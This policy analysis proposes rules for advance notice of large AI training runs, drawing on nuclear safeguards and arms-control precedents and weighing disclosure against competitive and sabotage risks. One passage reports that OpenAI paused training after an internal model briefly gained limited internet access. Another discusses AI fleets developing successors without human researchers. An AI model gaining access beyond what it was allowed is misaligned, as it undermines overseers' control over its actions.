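The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced a similar choice over new nuclear facilities. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and they need a facility's design to plan those checks. Each state's safeguards agreement sets out general principles, while a more technical document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, contains the details. Code 3.1 of the 1976 version required states to send the design, normally at least 180 days before the facility first received nuclear material.

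Acton (2009) explains in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that this gave inspectors too little time to prepare. A plant may take years to build, so it could be nearly complete before they heard of it. In the early 1990s the IAEA changed the code to require states to provide information as soon as they decide to build. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) adds that states must send fuller information as the design develops, through construction and up to the start of operations.

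Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 it announced it was suspending the change and returning to the 180-day rule, because its parliament had never ratified the new version. The IAEA replied that Iran could not change the arrangements alone and that the safeguards agreement had no mechanism for suspending them. Acton finds Iran's argument absurd, since its parliament had not ratified the original arrangements either.

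The disagreement became serious in September 2009, when Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, near Qom. The United States said construction had begun before March 2007, while even Iran still accepted that the modified code applied. Acton argues that Iran broke its obligations regardless of when construction began, and the IAEA's Director General also concluded that Iran had broken them. In 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to comply with its safeguards agreement, including the modified code (UN Security Council 2011).

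Iran changed its legal argument after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. In a statement carried by its state news agency, IRNA (2024), Iran described the modified code as one of the voluntary measures it had stopped in February 2021, using its rights under the deal. The EU maintains that the code "cannot unilaterally be suspended", and the IAEA still regards it as a legal obligation. Iran's new argument is weaker because it had first accepted the code twelve years before the deal. The IAEA says that of the states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, Iran is the only one not applying the modified code. As a result, inspectors have received no early designs for the new reactors Iran has announced.

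A declaration can reveal little without an inspection, as happened with another Iranian enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and the IAEA planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Under the modified code, Iran should have declared the plant when it decided to build it, which might have given inspectors time to see it before the war.

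Code 3.1 is a good precedent for moving a deadline once experience shows that it is too late, but its new deadline, tied to the decision to build, is a less useful model for AI training. A government's decision to build a reactor usually leaves permits, contracts and a construction site, whereas a company's decision to train a model can emerge gradually from trials, and outsiders may never learn when it happened. Even at Qom, the dispute was partly about when work began. A fixed period before the first training step is easier to check because the developer's logs should record that step. The dispute with Iran also suggests that an AI agreement should state who can change its deadline and whether any party may suspend it.

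### A lead time in two steps

Nuclear rules also show how to combine early notice with accurate information. When an operator repurposes a nuclear facility, a draft regulation from the UK government (2026) would require a preliminary design as soon as the operator decides on the change, the final design at least 200 days before work starts, and a description of the facility as built. A developer could similarly send an estimate 30 days before training and confirm the main figures 24 hours before. The agency would have a month to prepare, and the developer would not have to finish its plans that early.

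Thirty days' notice is too long for some runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with a million chips could complete one in three days and might have thought of it only the week before. One solution would be to require only the 24-hour notice for runs between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and both the 30-day and 24-hour notices above that. A million chips take about 29 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so developers would usually plan these larger runs well ahead. Testers would get less warning of smaller runs, but still more than they would from a report two weeks after a run crosses the threshold.

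These periods would suit a rule that only requires notice. An approval rule would need longer ones, so its designer would have to either accept a standstill or persuade developers to finalise their plans earlier.

### Who should file the notice

The developer is in the best position to file the notification because it knows which bookings belong to the same run, how much training the model has already had and whether it plans a long stage of reinforcement learning.

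A compute provider can use a reservation to alert the agency to a possible large training run before the booking begins, even without knowing what the customer plans to do with the chips. For example, a customer who books 50,000 H100-equivalents for 60 days could perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, just enough to cross the threshold.

Reservations are less informative when customers keep the same chips for years, because a long contract shows how much computing a developer has but not when it will start its next run. Rallies reports that existing customers were holding on to their capacity during the 2026 shortage.

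Asking providers to file could also create a conflict of interest. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of both Colossus sites, which belong to a direct competitor, SpaceX's AI business. If the owner had to file a full notice for its tenant, Anthropic would have to tell a rival what it planned to train and when.

The developer should therefore send the notice directly to its government, which would pass it to the international agency. The provider should separately report any reservation large enough to reach the threshold, without having to find out what the customer plans to train. Belfield's proposals for national regulation cover both kinds of information, since they include approval before training and usage reports from data centres. When the developer and provider are different companies, officials can compare their reports and ask about any large reservation for which they have received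 no notice.

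## Choosing what the notice says and who may read it

A developer sends its notice first to its own government, which decides how much to pass on. The international agency, rival governments, competitors and the public could each use the same facts differently. Launch notices are easier to share because, under the 1988 agreement, they contain little more than a date, a launch area and an impact area, while a training notice could contain much more.

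### What each item offers and gives away

Belfield lists eight items that a company could share before training.

| Item | What a recipient could do with it | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Reserve testers for the right weeks and guard the run while it lasts | The likely release date, and when there will be a finished model to steal |
| Expected FLOP | Check whether a threshold applies | The cost of the run and roughly how good the model will be |
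| Training data | Look for dangerous material and ask how the company guards against tampering | Datasets that competitors do not know about, and evidence for copyright lawsuits |
| Expected abilities | Prepare for particular kinds of misuse and compare the forecast with later tests | The quality of the company's next product |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Judge whether the company would notice an unexpected ability and stop | Weak points in its computer systems |
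| Location, owner, energy source and capacity of the cluster | Protect the site, find out who is responsible and estimate emissions | A target, and the developer's costs |
| Security measures | Judge whether they are good enough and offer help | The defences that an attacker has to get past |
| Planned tests, who will do them and how long they will have | See whether outside testers have enough time and support | Very little |

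The planned tests are the easiest item to publish. Companies already usually describe their testing when they release a model, and Belfield thinks naming the few organisations that do the testing would barely increase their risk of being hacked. For security measures, he suggests that a company publicly state only whether its protection meets its commitments. Its government would get the details, including the company's level on a five-level security scale devised by the research organisation RAND.

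For most of the other items, Belfield says someone must weigh the commercial harm against the public benefit, but he does not say which is greater. The answer depends partly on which items appear together. Officials want dates, compute, data and expected abilities in one document so they can check whether the figures are consistent with each other, but a competitor with the same document could do the same calculation.

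### How a competitor could use dates and compute

Suppose a competitor learns that a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP will start on 1 March and end on 24 July. It can work out a good deal more:

1. Dividing the FLOP by 145 days gives the speed of the cluster. At 40% utilisation, the developer must be using about 100,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Those chips will work for about 350 million chip-hours. At rental prices of $2.35 to $3.39 an hour, the computing will cost roughly $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion.
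3. The competitor can estimate the launch date by adding the developer's usual gap between the end of training and release. With a gap of two months, the model will come out in late September.
4. Comparing the compute with that of the developer's previous model suggests how much better the new one will be.

The competitor could then bring its own launch forward to early September, cut its prices in August, or offer customers long contracts before they see the new model.

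The performance estimate is the least reliable of these, because better training methods can make a model much stronger without using more compute. The launch date is probably the most damaging to disclose. If the notice gave the start date and exact compute, a competitor that knew the size of the cluster could calculate the end date even if the notice left it out.

### How sensitive the dates are in practice

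No one appears to have measured what a company loses when others learn its training dates, but companies' own announcements give some indication. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. He gave the public at least a month's notice of a large run, although the quoted passage does not include its exact start date, size or location.

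On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that in September it had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models to work on safety, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business news report. OpenAI said the pause had hurt its competitive position. The disclosure came at least two months after the pause began.

Both companies were arguing for limits on AI development, so they had reasons to publicise these delays, and both chose what to reveal. A compulsory notice would take away that choice. Even so, Anthropic's announcement suggests that the month of a run is not always too sensitive to publish. More exact dates may be more sensitive. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In such a close race, a competitor could gain from knowing a launch date to within a few days.

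Outsiders such as Epoch AI already track the largest clusters, but they can't tell from construction when a company will start a particular run, only how much computing power it will have. Companies seem to guard their compute figures most closely, since they often withhold them even after releasing a model. This may be partly to avoid attention from regulators.

### Competition law and share prices

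Competition law restricts what rival companies may tell one another, because they could use the information to avoid competing. Belfield notes that competition authorities sometimes treat costs and release dates as sensitive. He argues that giving such information to a government or to the whole public should cause no legal problems, unlike sharing it privately with a few competitors. He suggests that companies that need to learn from one another's security practices do so through a third party or the government.

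Publishing the notices might weaken competition between developers. In 2016 the European Commission accepted commitments from fourteen container shipping companies that had been publicly announcing planned price rises, because it was concerned that the announcements helped them coordinate. Training dates differ from prices, but a few developers that could see one another's schedules might still find it easier to avoid launching at the same time. A confidential notice avoids this risk as long as officials do not pass it to other developers.

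Publicly traded companies, such as Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, face further rules on information that could move their share price. American rules stop these companies from privately giving investors or analysts important unpublished information. They do not stop a company from filing it confidentially with a government, because the government is not receiving it as an investor. European rules generally require publicly traded companies to publish such information promptly, but allow a delay if the company has a legitimate reason, can keep the information secret and does not mislead the public.

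A confidential notice should therefore be compatible with both sets of rules, but it increases the number of people who could trade on the information or leak it. One run may have little effect on the share price of a company as large as Alphabet, but it could matter far more to a small data-centre owner whose main customer is about to start or abandon a run. Anyone who handles notices should be barred from trading in the companies affected, and the agency should keep a record of who has read each notice. National authorities may find it hard to prosecute an official who trades from abroad, which is another reason to send less detail overseas.

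### What a rival state could do with a notice

In March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, interrupting banking and payments (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Georgia Tech calls this the first deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centres, although it is less clear that Iran meant to hit the one in Bahrain. An attacker needs only a data centre's address for such a strike, not knowledge of what its computers are doing.

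Theft and quieter sabotage are also realistic threats. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes AI data centres as tempting targets for China and Russia and says they are not on course to withstand the most capable state attackers. A report described in Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reached a similar conclusion about new American sites.

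Since outsiders can often find the largest sites, a notice would mainly add information about timing. Someone who wants to corrupt the training data has to act before the model trains on it, so the start date gives them a deadline. A thief would care more about the end date, when the weights are most valuable. Dates matter less to someone who wants to destroy the machines, because the developer can resume the run if it still has a saved copy of the model and can find other chips. A rival could use the compute figure to decide how large a run it needs to catch up.

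In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one country seemed about to build superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, because they could not trust that country to leave them independent. The threat of sabotage could deter every country from racing ahead. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja write that an attack would clearly be justified if a large fleet of AI systems were developing their successors without human researchers.

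Some American analysts are already considering attacks of this kind. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that the US government consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China is close to being the first to build AI that matches humans at most tasks.

Critics doubt the threat would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a country can advance in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Its rival may also fear retaliation, because the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates that physically destroying data centres would delay a country by roughly one to five years, and warns against relying on such attacks to hold back AI indefinitely.

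Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into steps and gives each a rough probability:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70%).
- In that case, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that someone can take the threat seriously without thinking it the most likely outcome. Delaney also expects China to prefer cyberattacks to missiles, because states already carry out cyberattacks routinely. The dates in a notice would help an attacker most with these milder attacks.

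Supporters of MAIM could reply that notices make sabotage less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments are more likely to attack in panic when they cannot see what a rival is doing. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that partial information can mislead. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence. They could also miss a real advance that needed few chips, as many did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The article also notes that closer observation makes it easier to steal a rival's methods.

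A training notice could correct a mistaken belief about the size of a run, but compute alone would not show whether AI systems were developing their successors by themselves. None of Belfield's eight items covers this directly. Adding a question about it would do little good, because a developer whose systems were doing this would have a strong reason to answer no, and an honest yes might provoke an attack.

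The security argument therefore supports telling rival governments enough to know that a large run is coming, but not enough to help them locate it or time an attack. Wildeford and Delaney discuss deliberately keeping a rival unsure of where and how to strike, a strategy they call risky. Total secrecy would also rule out notices. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI projects harder to disrupt. That would complement notices better, because a developer whose work can survive an attack has less to lose by announcing it.

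### Ways to reveal less

A designer can make a notice less revealing in several ways, each of which makes it less useful for at least one purpose.

| Remedy | What it mainly protects | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| A month instead of an exact date | Launch plans and the timing of attacks | Testers' planning, and comparison with power readings |
| A range of compute instead of one figure | Cost and expected performance | The record of what the developer planned |
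| Full details to the home government, a summary abroad | Sites, security and data | Foreign governments' ability to prepare, check the details or object |
| Publication only after release | Launch plans | Preparation by schools and other public bodies |
| A sealed notice, opened only if someone questions it | Everything inside | Preparation, preventing misreadings and stopping a run |

Giving a month instead of a date hides the start date only if everyone uses fixed calendar months. If developers choose their own windows, readers may assume that the start falls in the middle. The day the notice arrives can also reveal the start date, since many developers will file exactly 30 days before they start. Governments could forward summaries once a week and let developers file early, so that readers can't work out the start date by counting forward 30 days.

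The compute ranges need to be wide enough to hide a run's cost but narrow enough to be informative. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals for international thresholds at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Notices begin at 10²⁶, so none of these thresholds could separate one range from another. Four ranges above that level, divided at 3 × 10²⁶, 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁷, would work better. A competitor that knew only that a run lay between 3 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP could estimate its computing cost only as between about $0.5 billion and $2.4 billion. But a developer could plan a run near the bottom of that range and then triple it without contradicting its notice.

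The full details of a run are safest if only the home government holds them, but other countries then have to trust its summary. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would instead let the United States and China examine each other's declared runs. A rule that requires approval needs something like this, because nobody can sensibly approve a run from a one-line summary, but a rule that only requires notice can work with less disclosure.

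Even a summary may reach the developer's competitors. AI Frontiers notes that leading Chinese companies have close ties to the government and must assist it when asked. American officials may also want to help American companies. Whoever writes the summary should therefore assume that competitors will read it.

Delaying publication does little harm if the agency and the home government receive the notice on time. The public can still compare the company's promises with what it did, though only after release. Schools and job centres would have to rely on the company's announcements or on a general warning from their government.

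A sealed notice uses a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. The developer writes the full notice, adds a long random number, calculates the hash and sends only the result to the agency. In a dispute, the developer hands over the notice and the random number, and the agency repeats the calculation. Changing even one character produces a different result, so the developer can't rewrite its plan afterwards without the agency detecting it.

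The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a notice containing one of 365 dates, one of 100 compute figures and one of 20 sites would have only 730,000 possible combinations, and an ordinary laptop could try them all almost instantly.

The seal shows that nobody has changed the notice, but not that the notice was true. A dishonest developer could also file several sealed notices and open whichever best matched what it did, so the agency should accept only one notice per run, number every notice it receives and treat a refusal to open one as a breach. The agency also needs evidence to compare with the opened notice. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that secure, privacy-preserving inspection methods could remove much of the concern about secrecy, if researchers can develop them for AI chips.

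Sending a short readable summary and sealing the details makes more sense than sealing the whole notice, which would leave the agency with a record but almost no warning. *AI Security Priorities (2026)* recommends a similar division for deterring attacks on AI companies, in which the government states its red lines publicly but keeps its possible responses and intelligence sources secret.

### A specimen notice

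The following notice describes an imaginary run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The developer sends the full version to its home government by 8 February 2027, 30 days before training starts. The government passes the summary to the international agency, which shares it with other members.

| Field | Full notice to the home government | Summary for the agency and its members |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference number | 2027-014 | 2027-014 |
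| 2. Developer and contact | Example AI Ltd, with a telephone number that someone answers at any hour | The home government's contact office |
| 3. First training step | 10 March 2027 | March 2027 |
| 4. Expected end | 21 May 2027 | Withheld |
| 5. Total compute | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, accurate to within 30% | 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 6. Earlier training | None | New model |
| 7. Sites and machines | Addresses, owner and 800,000 H100-equivalents | Country |
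| 8. Training data | Main types and amounts, share of biological sequences, checks for tampering | Biological sequences are not the main data |
| 9. Expected abilities | Forecast for each of the company's risk thresholds | Sealed |
| 10. Monitoring during training | Tests, how often they take place and which results would stop the run | The home government has the plan |
| 11. Security | Security level, known weaknesses and help needed | The home government has an assessment |
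| 12. Tests after training | Names of testers, their access and eight weeks of testing | Outside testers will have eight weeks |
| 13. Seal | Full text and random number | Hash of the full notice |

The reference number links later messages to the same run and lets the agency recognise a run that two governments have reported. The developer's name is of little use abroad, because the agency can send questions through the home government. Withholding the name protects the developer only modestly, since few companies can train at this scale and readers will often guess correctly.

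The home government needs exact dates to protect the run and reserve testers. Other governments need only the month to know that a large run is coming. They do not need the end date unless they will test the model themselves, and that date would be especially useful to a thief. The compute estimate may be off by up to 30%, as in the European guidelines, and the range in the summary covers that whole margin. The notice needs a field on earlier training because the compute used for it also counts towards the threshold.

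Only the governments that protect a site need its address. If an American company trains a model in the Gulf, for example, the host government needs the location and dates so that it can defend the site, but not the data or the forecast of the model's abilities. The agency needs to know which country the site is in so that it can compare the notice with other information about large data centres there.

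The only information about the training data that the summary includes is whether it consists mainly of biological sequences. Readers would need to know this if the rule, like Biden's order, set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on such data. The forecast of the model's abilities would interest competitors and foreign armed forces more than almost anything else in the notice. The agency would mainly use the forecast later, to compare it with test results, so the forecast can stay sealed until someone questions it.

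Foreign governments learn very little from the entries on monitoring and security, and cannot check them. But these entries make the home government responsible for having the documents, and the sealed notice could later expose a false statement. The time allowed for testing is safe to share, and the developer could also publish the testers' names.

The 24-hour confirmation should stay with the home government, because forwarding it would reveal the start date. But if developers have to give only 24 hours' notice of runs between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, other governments, which receive forwarded notices weekly, would often hear of such a run after it had started. A three-day run might already be over. If they must hear of every run beforehand, the designer has to either let them learn the date or require earlier notice of these smaller runs.

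## Handling changes to a notified run

The start date, compute or training data for a run may change after the developer has sent the notice. Missile tests are also delayed by weather or technical faults, but the flight is over within an hour and nobody can extend it. Training lasts for weeks or months, during which machines fail, managers move chips to other projects, and the developer may stop sooner or continue for longer because of early results. An advance-notice rule therefore has to specify which changes a developer must report and how soon.

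### How training plans change

A run may start late because its chips arrive late or do not yet work properly. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes problems in training Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 60 servers with Nvidia's new B200 chips. Some of the usual software did not yet support the chips. When engineers expanded the job from 16 servers to 60, the speed fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, apparently for each chip, and they had to adjust the system repeatedly to restore it. A run planned to take 145 days at the higher speed would take about 187 days if such a problem were never solved.

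A single failed chip can halt a whole training run. *MoFa* (2025) lists other causes of interruption, including network faults, software errors and decisions by staff to retune the run or use the machines for something else. *GoCkpt* (2025) reports that the training of Meta's Llama 3 stopped about once every three hours over 54 days, or more than 400 times. It also cites a study of Alibaba's systems in which 43% of the most demanding training jobs failed, although a restart fixed most failures. These are the clearest figures on how often runs are interrupted, but they date from before 2025, and newer chips and software may have changed the rates.

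Training can also go wrong when every machine is working. The loss, the measure of error that training should reduce, sometimes jumps for no obvious reason. *BootSeer* (2025) explains that engineers then go back to a saved copy from before the jump and may restart several times while they look for the cause. *K2-V2* (2025), the record of an openly published model, shows that the vast majority of that model's jumps came in the first 40% of training. The team let the run continue through a narrow jump but went back to a saved copy after a cluster of wide ones.

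The same group, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, published one of the most detailed recent records in *K2-Horizon* (2026). It covers six models, and the released logs list 58 training runs. The team trained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases and updated the data mix for the second. The smallest model's answers became less varied during reinforcement learning in mathematics, so the team alternated mathematics with coding. Two other models tended to get stuck repeating themselves, so the team added a training stage to correct this.

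Extra training stages can change a run's end date much more than they change its total compute. After reinforcement learning, one team tested its largest model for remaining weaknesses and trained it on examples chosen to fix them. This stage took 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training but used about 2% as many tokens as pre-training.

*K2-Horizon* also illustrates why extending a run that is going well is becoming easier. Developers have often reduced the size of each adjustment to the parameters on a schedule that reaches its lowest point at the planned end, which works well only if they choose the length of the run in advance. For five of its six models, the team instead kept the adjustments at a constant size throughout pre-training and averaged the last few saved copies of each model. A developer using this method can continue for another month without redesigning the schedule.

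These records come from fairly small projects. Pre-training the largest K2-Horizon model took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the proposed threshold. The companies that train the biggest models rarely publish their logs, so it is hard to know how often their plans change. They sometimes announce a pause, though. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning on its next models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of this kind on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

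OpenAI halted training again in September, after an internal model briefly gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* shows that the company disclosed this on 23 October, over a month before the statement that Yicai reported. Both pauses were safety measures, and a rule should not discourage such measures by making them burdensome to report.

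### Anthropic's postponed run

Anthropic postponed its next model's pre-training from November to January, which makes it a useful test for a notice rule. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks. The company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

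Suppose Anthropic planned to start a training run on 23 November, expected it to use more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and then postponed it to 4 January. A rule requiring notice 30 days before the start and confirmation 24 hours before it would have worked as follows.

| Date | What the rule would have required |
|---|---|
| 24 October | A notice giving 23 November as the start date |
| When Anthropic decided to delay | An amendment giving the new date, or a withdrawal if it had none |
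| 22 November | No confirmation, because training was no longer about to start |
| 30 November | Nothing new, since the government would already know what Amodei announced |
| 5 December | A new notice for 4 January, if Anthropic had withdrawn the old one |
| 3 January | Confirmation that training will start the next day |

Amodei did not say when Anthropic made the decision. If it decided before 24 October, it would not yet have sent a notice, so it would have had nothing to correct. If it decided later and the rule did not require amendments, the government would have noticed on 22 November that the confirmation was missing, but would have had to ask why or wait for the public announcement. If Anthropic had planned a run between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, the proposed rule would have required only the message on 3 January. A short lead time gives the government less warning, but it means that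 most changes happen before the developer has sent any notice.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in starting pre-training will postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would use the time for post-training, as it might have done anyway. An agency could not tell this from an amended start date, so it should not assume that a postponed run leaves the developer's chips idle.

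According to Lifland, Amodei also proposes that companies complete a risk assessment whenever they start training a new frontier model. If a company attached this assessment to its notice, it would also need to update the assessment when it amended the notice. Anthropic's delay was meant to change the security that the assessment would describe.

### The market reaction on 30 November

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), and closed 15.9% higher at $106.45. Investors do not seem to have punished the company for the delay, but the rise is poor evidence that they welcomed it.

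The shares were already recovering after dropping below their initial price of $83 the week before, and had gained about 11% on Friday 27 November. On Monday the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The index's rise accounts for only a small part of Anthropic's gain.

News about encryption probably mattered more. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break widely used codes, and Reuters reported on Monday that the company was planning an announcement about encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, Tangermann (2026) treats the encryption news as the most important of several causes. Amodei's essay also contained other news, such as the transfer of more than 100 employees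 from building models to safety and security work. Nobody can separate the effect of the delay from the effects of this other news using one day's prices, and good news about encryption could even have hidden a fall caused by the delay.

Officials who received an amendment before the announcement would still have known something that investors did not. The ban on trading by people who handle notices should therefore also cover amendments and withdrawals.

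### Three ways to deal with changes

One option is to let a notice stay valid for a short period, which is four days in the 1988 agreement. The developer may start at any time in that period without sending another notice, but must send a new one if it starts later. Four days is short for training, where a problem with new chips can take weeks to solve, but a designer could choose 14 days, as Russia and China did. This rule is easy to administer, but it covers only changes to the start date. A training run can also grow after it starts, which a rule written for missiles did not need to cover.

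Tolerance bands cover the run's total compute as well as its start date. The developer sends an amendment only when it expects either to fall outside a fixed margin, for example seven days either way for the date and 30% for compute. The wider margin for compute matches the accuracy the specimen notice requires. The draft treaty's list of pre-approved changes works similarly for changes to training code.

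A third possibility is a rolling forecast, which the developer updates on a schedule whether or not anything has changed. The Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reports would have worked this way. The report due on 15 October 2026 would have included Anthropic's run whether the company expected to start it in November or January. Scheduled updates save the developer from deciding whether a change is large enough to report, but they leave the agency with old information between updates.

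The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a scheduled forecast with updates at short notice. Its Verification Annex covers some chemicals that industry uses in large amounts but that could also help to make weapons. For these chemicals, each state must declare the activities it expects at its plants at least 60 days before the calendar year begins. If a plant plans a further activity after that, the state must declare it at least five days before it starts. Within 90 days after the year ends, the state must also declare what the plants did.

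A five-day rule would have closed the main gap in the Commerce Department's proposal. A developer that decided in late July to start training on 1 September would have had to report the run by 27 August instead of in October. The rule would also help with runs between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, which other governments may hear about too late if they receive summaries only once a week. If notices arrive evenly through the week, these governments would receive the summary before training starts about one time in seven when notice is due 24 hours ahead, and about five times in seven when it is due five days ahead.

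The chemical rule is an imperfect model, though. It deals with activities that a state adds to its plans, so an AI rule would need separate provisions for runs that a developer delays, cancels or extends. Many chemical plants also make the same products every year, so their work is easier to forecast than a developer's next model.

### One run under all three rules

Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents, from 1 March to 24 July 2027, and the rule requires 30 days' notice even for a run of this size. On 19 February, the developer learns that late chips will delay the start to 22 March, which moves the expected end to 14 August. On 10 May, it restarts from a saved copy after the loss jumps. On 20 July, pleased with the results, it decides to continue to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which moves the expected end to 11 October.

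In this example, the developer gives initial notice on 30 January, and the rolling forecast then arrives on the 15th of each month. The validity period is 14 days, and the tolerance bands are seven days and 30%. The developer must send an amendment within two days of learning that the run will fall outside a band. The table leaves out the 24-hour confirmation, which would add one message in every case.

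| Date in 2027 | 14-day validity | Tolerance bands | Monthly forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Message 1: the agency expects 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from 1 March | Message 1: the same | Message 1: the same |
| 15 February | No message | No message | Message 2: no change |
| 20 February | Message 2: a new notice for 22 March | Message 2: the start moves to 22 March | No message; the agency still expects 1 March |
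| 15 March | The agency expects the start in a week | The agency expects the start in a week | Message 3: the agency learns of the delay |
| 10 May | No message about the restart | No message about the restart | Message 5 mentions it on 15 May |
| 22 July | The agency still expects 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Message 3: the total rises to 7 × 10²⁶ | The agency still expects 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 15 August | The agency wrongly thinks the run has ended | The agency expects the end on 11 October | Message 8: the agency learns of the extension |
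| 15 October | The agency has not heard about the extension | The agency expects the run to have ended | Message 10: the run has ended |
| Total messages | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The monthly forecast produces the most messages, but the agency still learns of both important changes late. For the first two weeks of March, the agency wrongly believes that training has begun. It learns of the extension on 15 August, a day after the run passed its original total. Weekly forecasts would reduce these delays but require about 37 messages, most of them reporting no change.

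The validity period handles the late start well because the developer learned of the delay early enough. If the chips had failed on 1 March, the developer would have had to wait until 31 March to start training, even if engineers had fixed the problem by 22 March. The more serious defect is that the agency never learns of the extension. Testers who reserved the second half of August would find that the model was not ready, and under the rule they would have no way to learn when to come back.

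With tolerance bands, the developer sends only one more message, and the agency still gets the information it needs. The agency learns about the extension on 22 July, about nine weeks before the run passes the upper limit of its 30% band, 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer does not report the restart because it did not change the plan enough to matter. If every restart required an amendment, the developer of a run interrupted as often as Llama 3's would file about eight a day.

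Other governments would receive even fewer messages if the agency had only the summary in the specimen notice. The old and new start dates are both in March, and the old and new compute figures are both between 3 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, so neither change would alter the summary. Only the home government and any foreign testers who had agreed to examine the model would need the amendments.

Tolerance bands are the better choice mainly because the important changes reach the agency soonest. The number of messages should not decide the matter, since with one run a week above 10²⁶ FLOP, even ten messages per run would come to only about 520 a year.

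A few further rules would make the bands work:

- A developer may postpone a run by sending an amendment, but if it wants to start earlier than the band allows, it must give the full 30 days' notice again. Otherwise it could announce a run for June and begin in March.
- An extension should not require a new waiting period under a rule that only requires notice. The developer should report the decision within two days and before the run leaves its band.
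- New training data needs an amendment if it would change an answer in the summary, for example if biological sequences become the main data.
- When training finishes, stops early or is cancelled, the developer should say so within a week. This lets testers release or use the time they have reserved.

### Preventing misuse

A developer could file a notice for every month of the year and then train whenever it liked. This would comply with the rule, but the agency would have little idea which notices to take seriously. A developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete only about two and a half runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so it could not intend to carry out all 12 notified runs. The home government knows which chips each notice refers to, so it should reject a notice that needs the same chips at the same time as another unless the developer withdraws one of them. A notice should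 also expire if training has not started within its band and the developer has not amended it.

Repeated cancellations suggest such blanket notices, but one or two do not, as Anthropic's delay illustrates. The agency could publish how many of each country's notices led to a run, without naming companies. If a developer cancelled more than half of its notices over two years, its government could ask for internal budgets or chip bookings to show that later plans were genuine. Fining every cancellation would be a mistake because it would penalise developers for stopping runs that had become unsafe.

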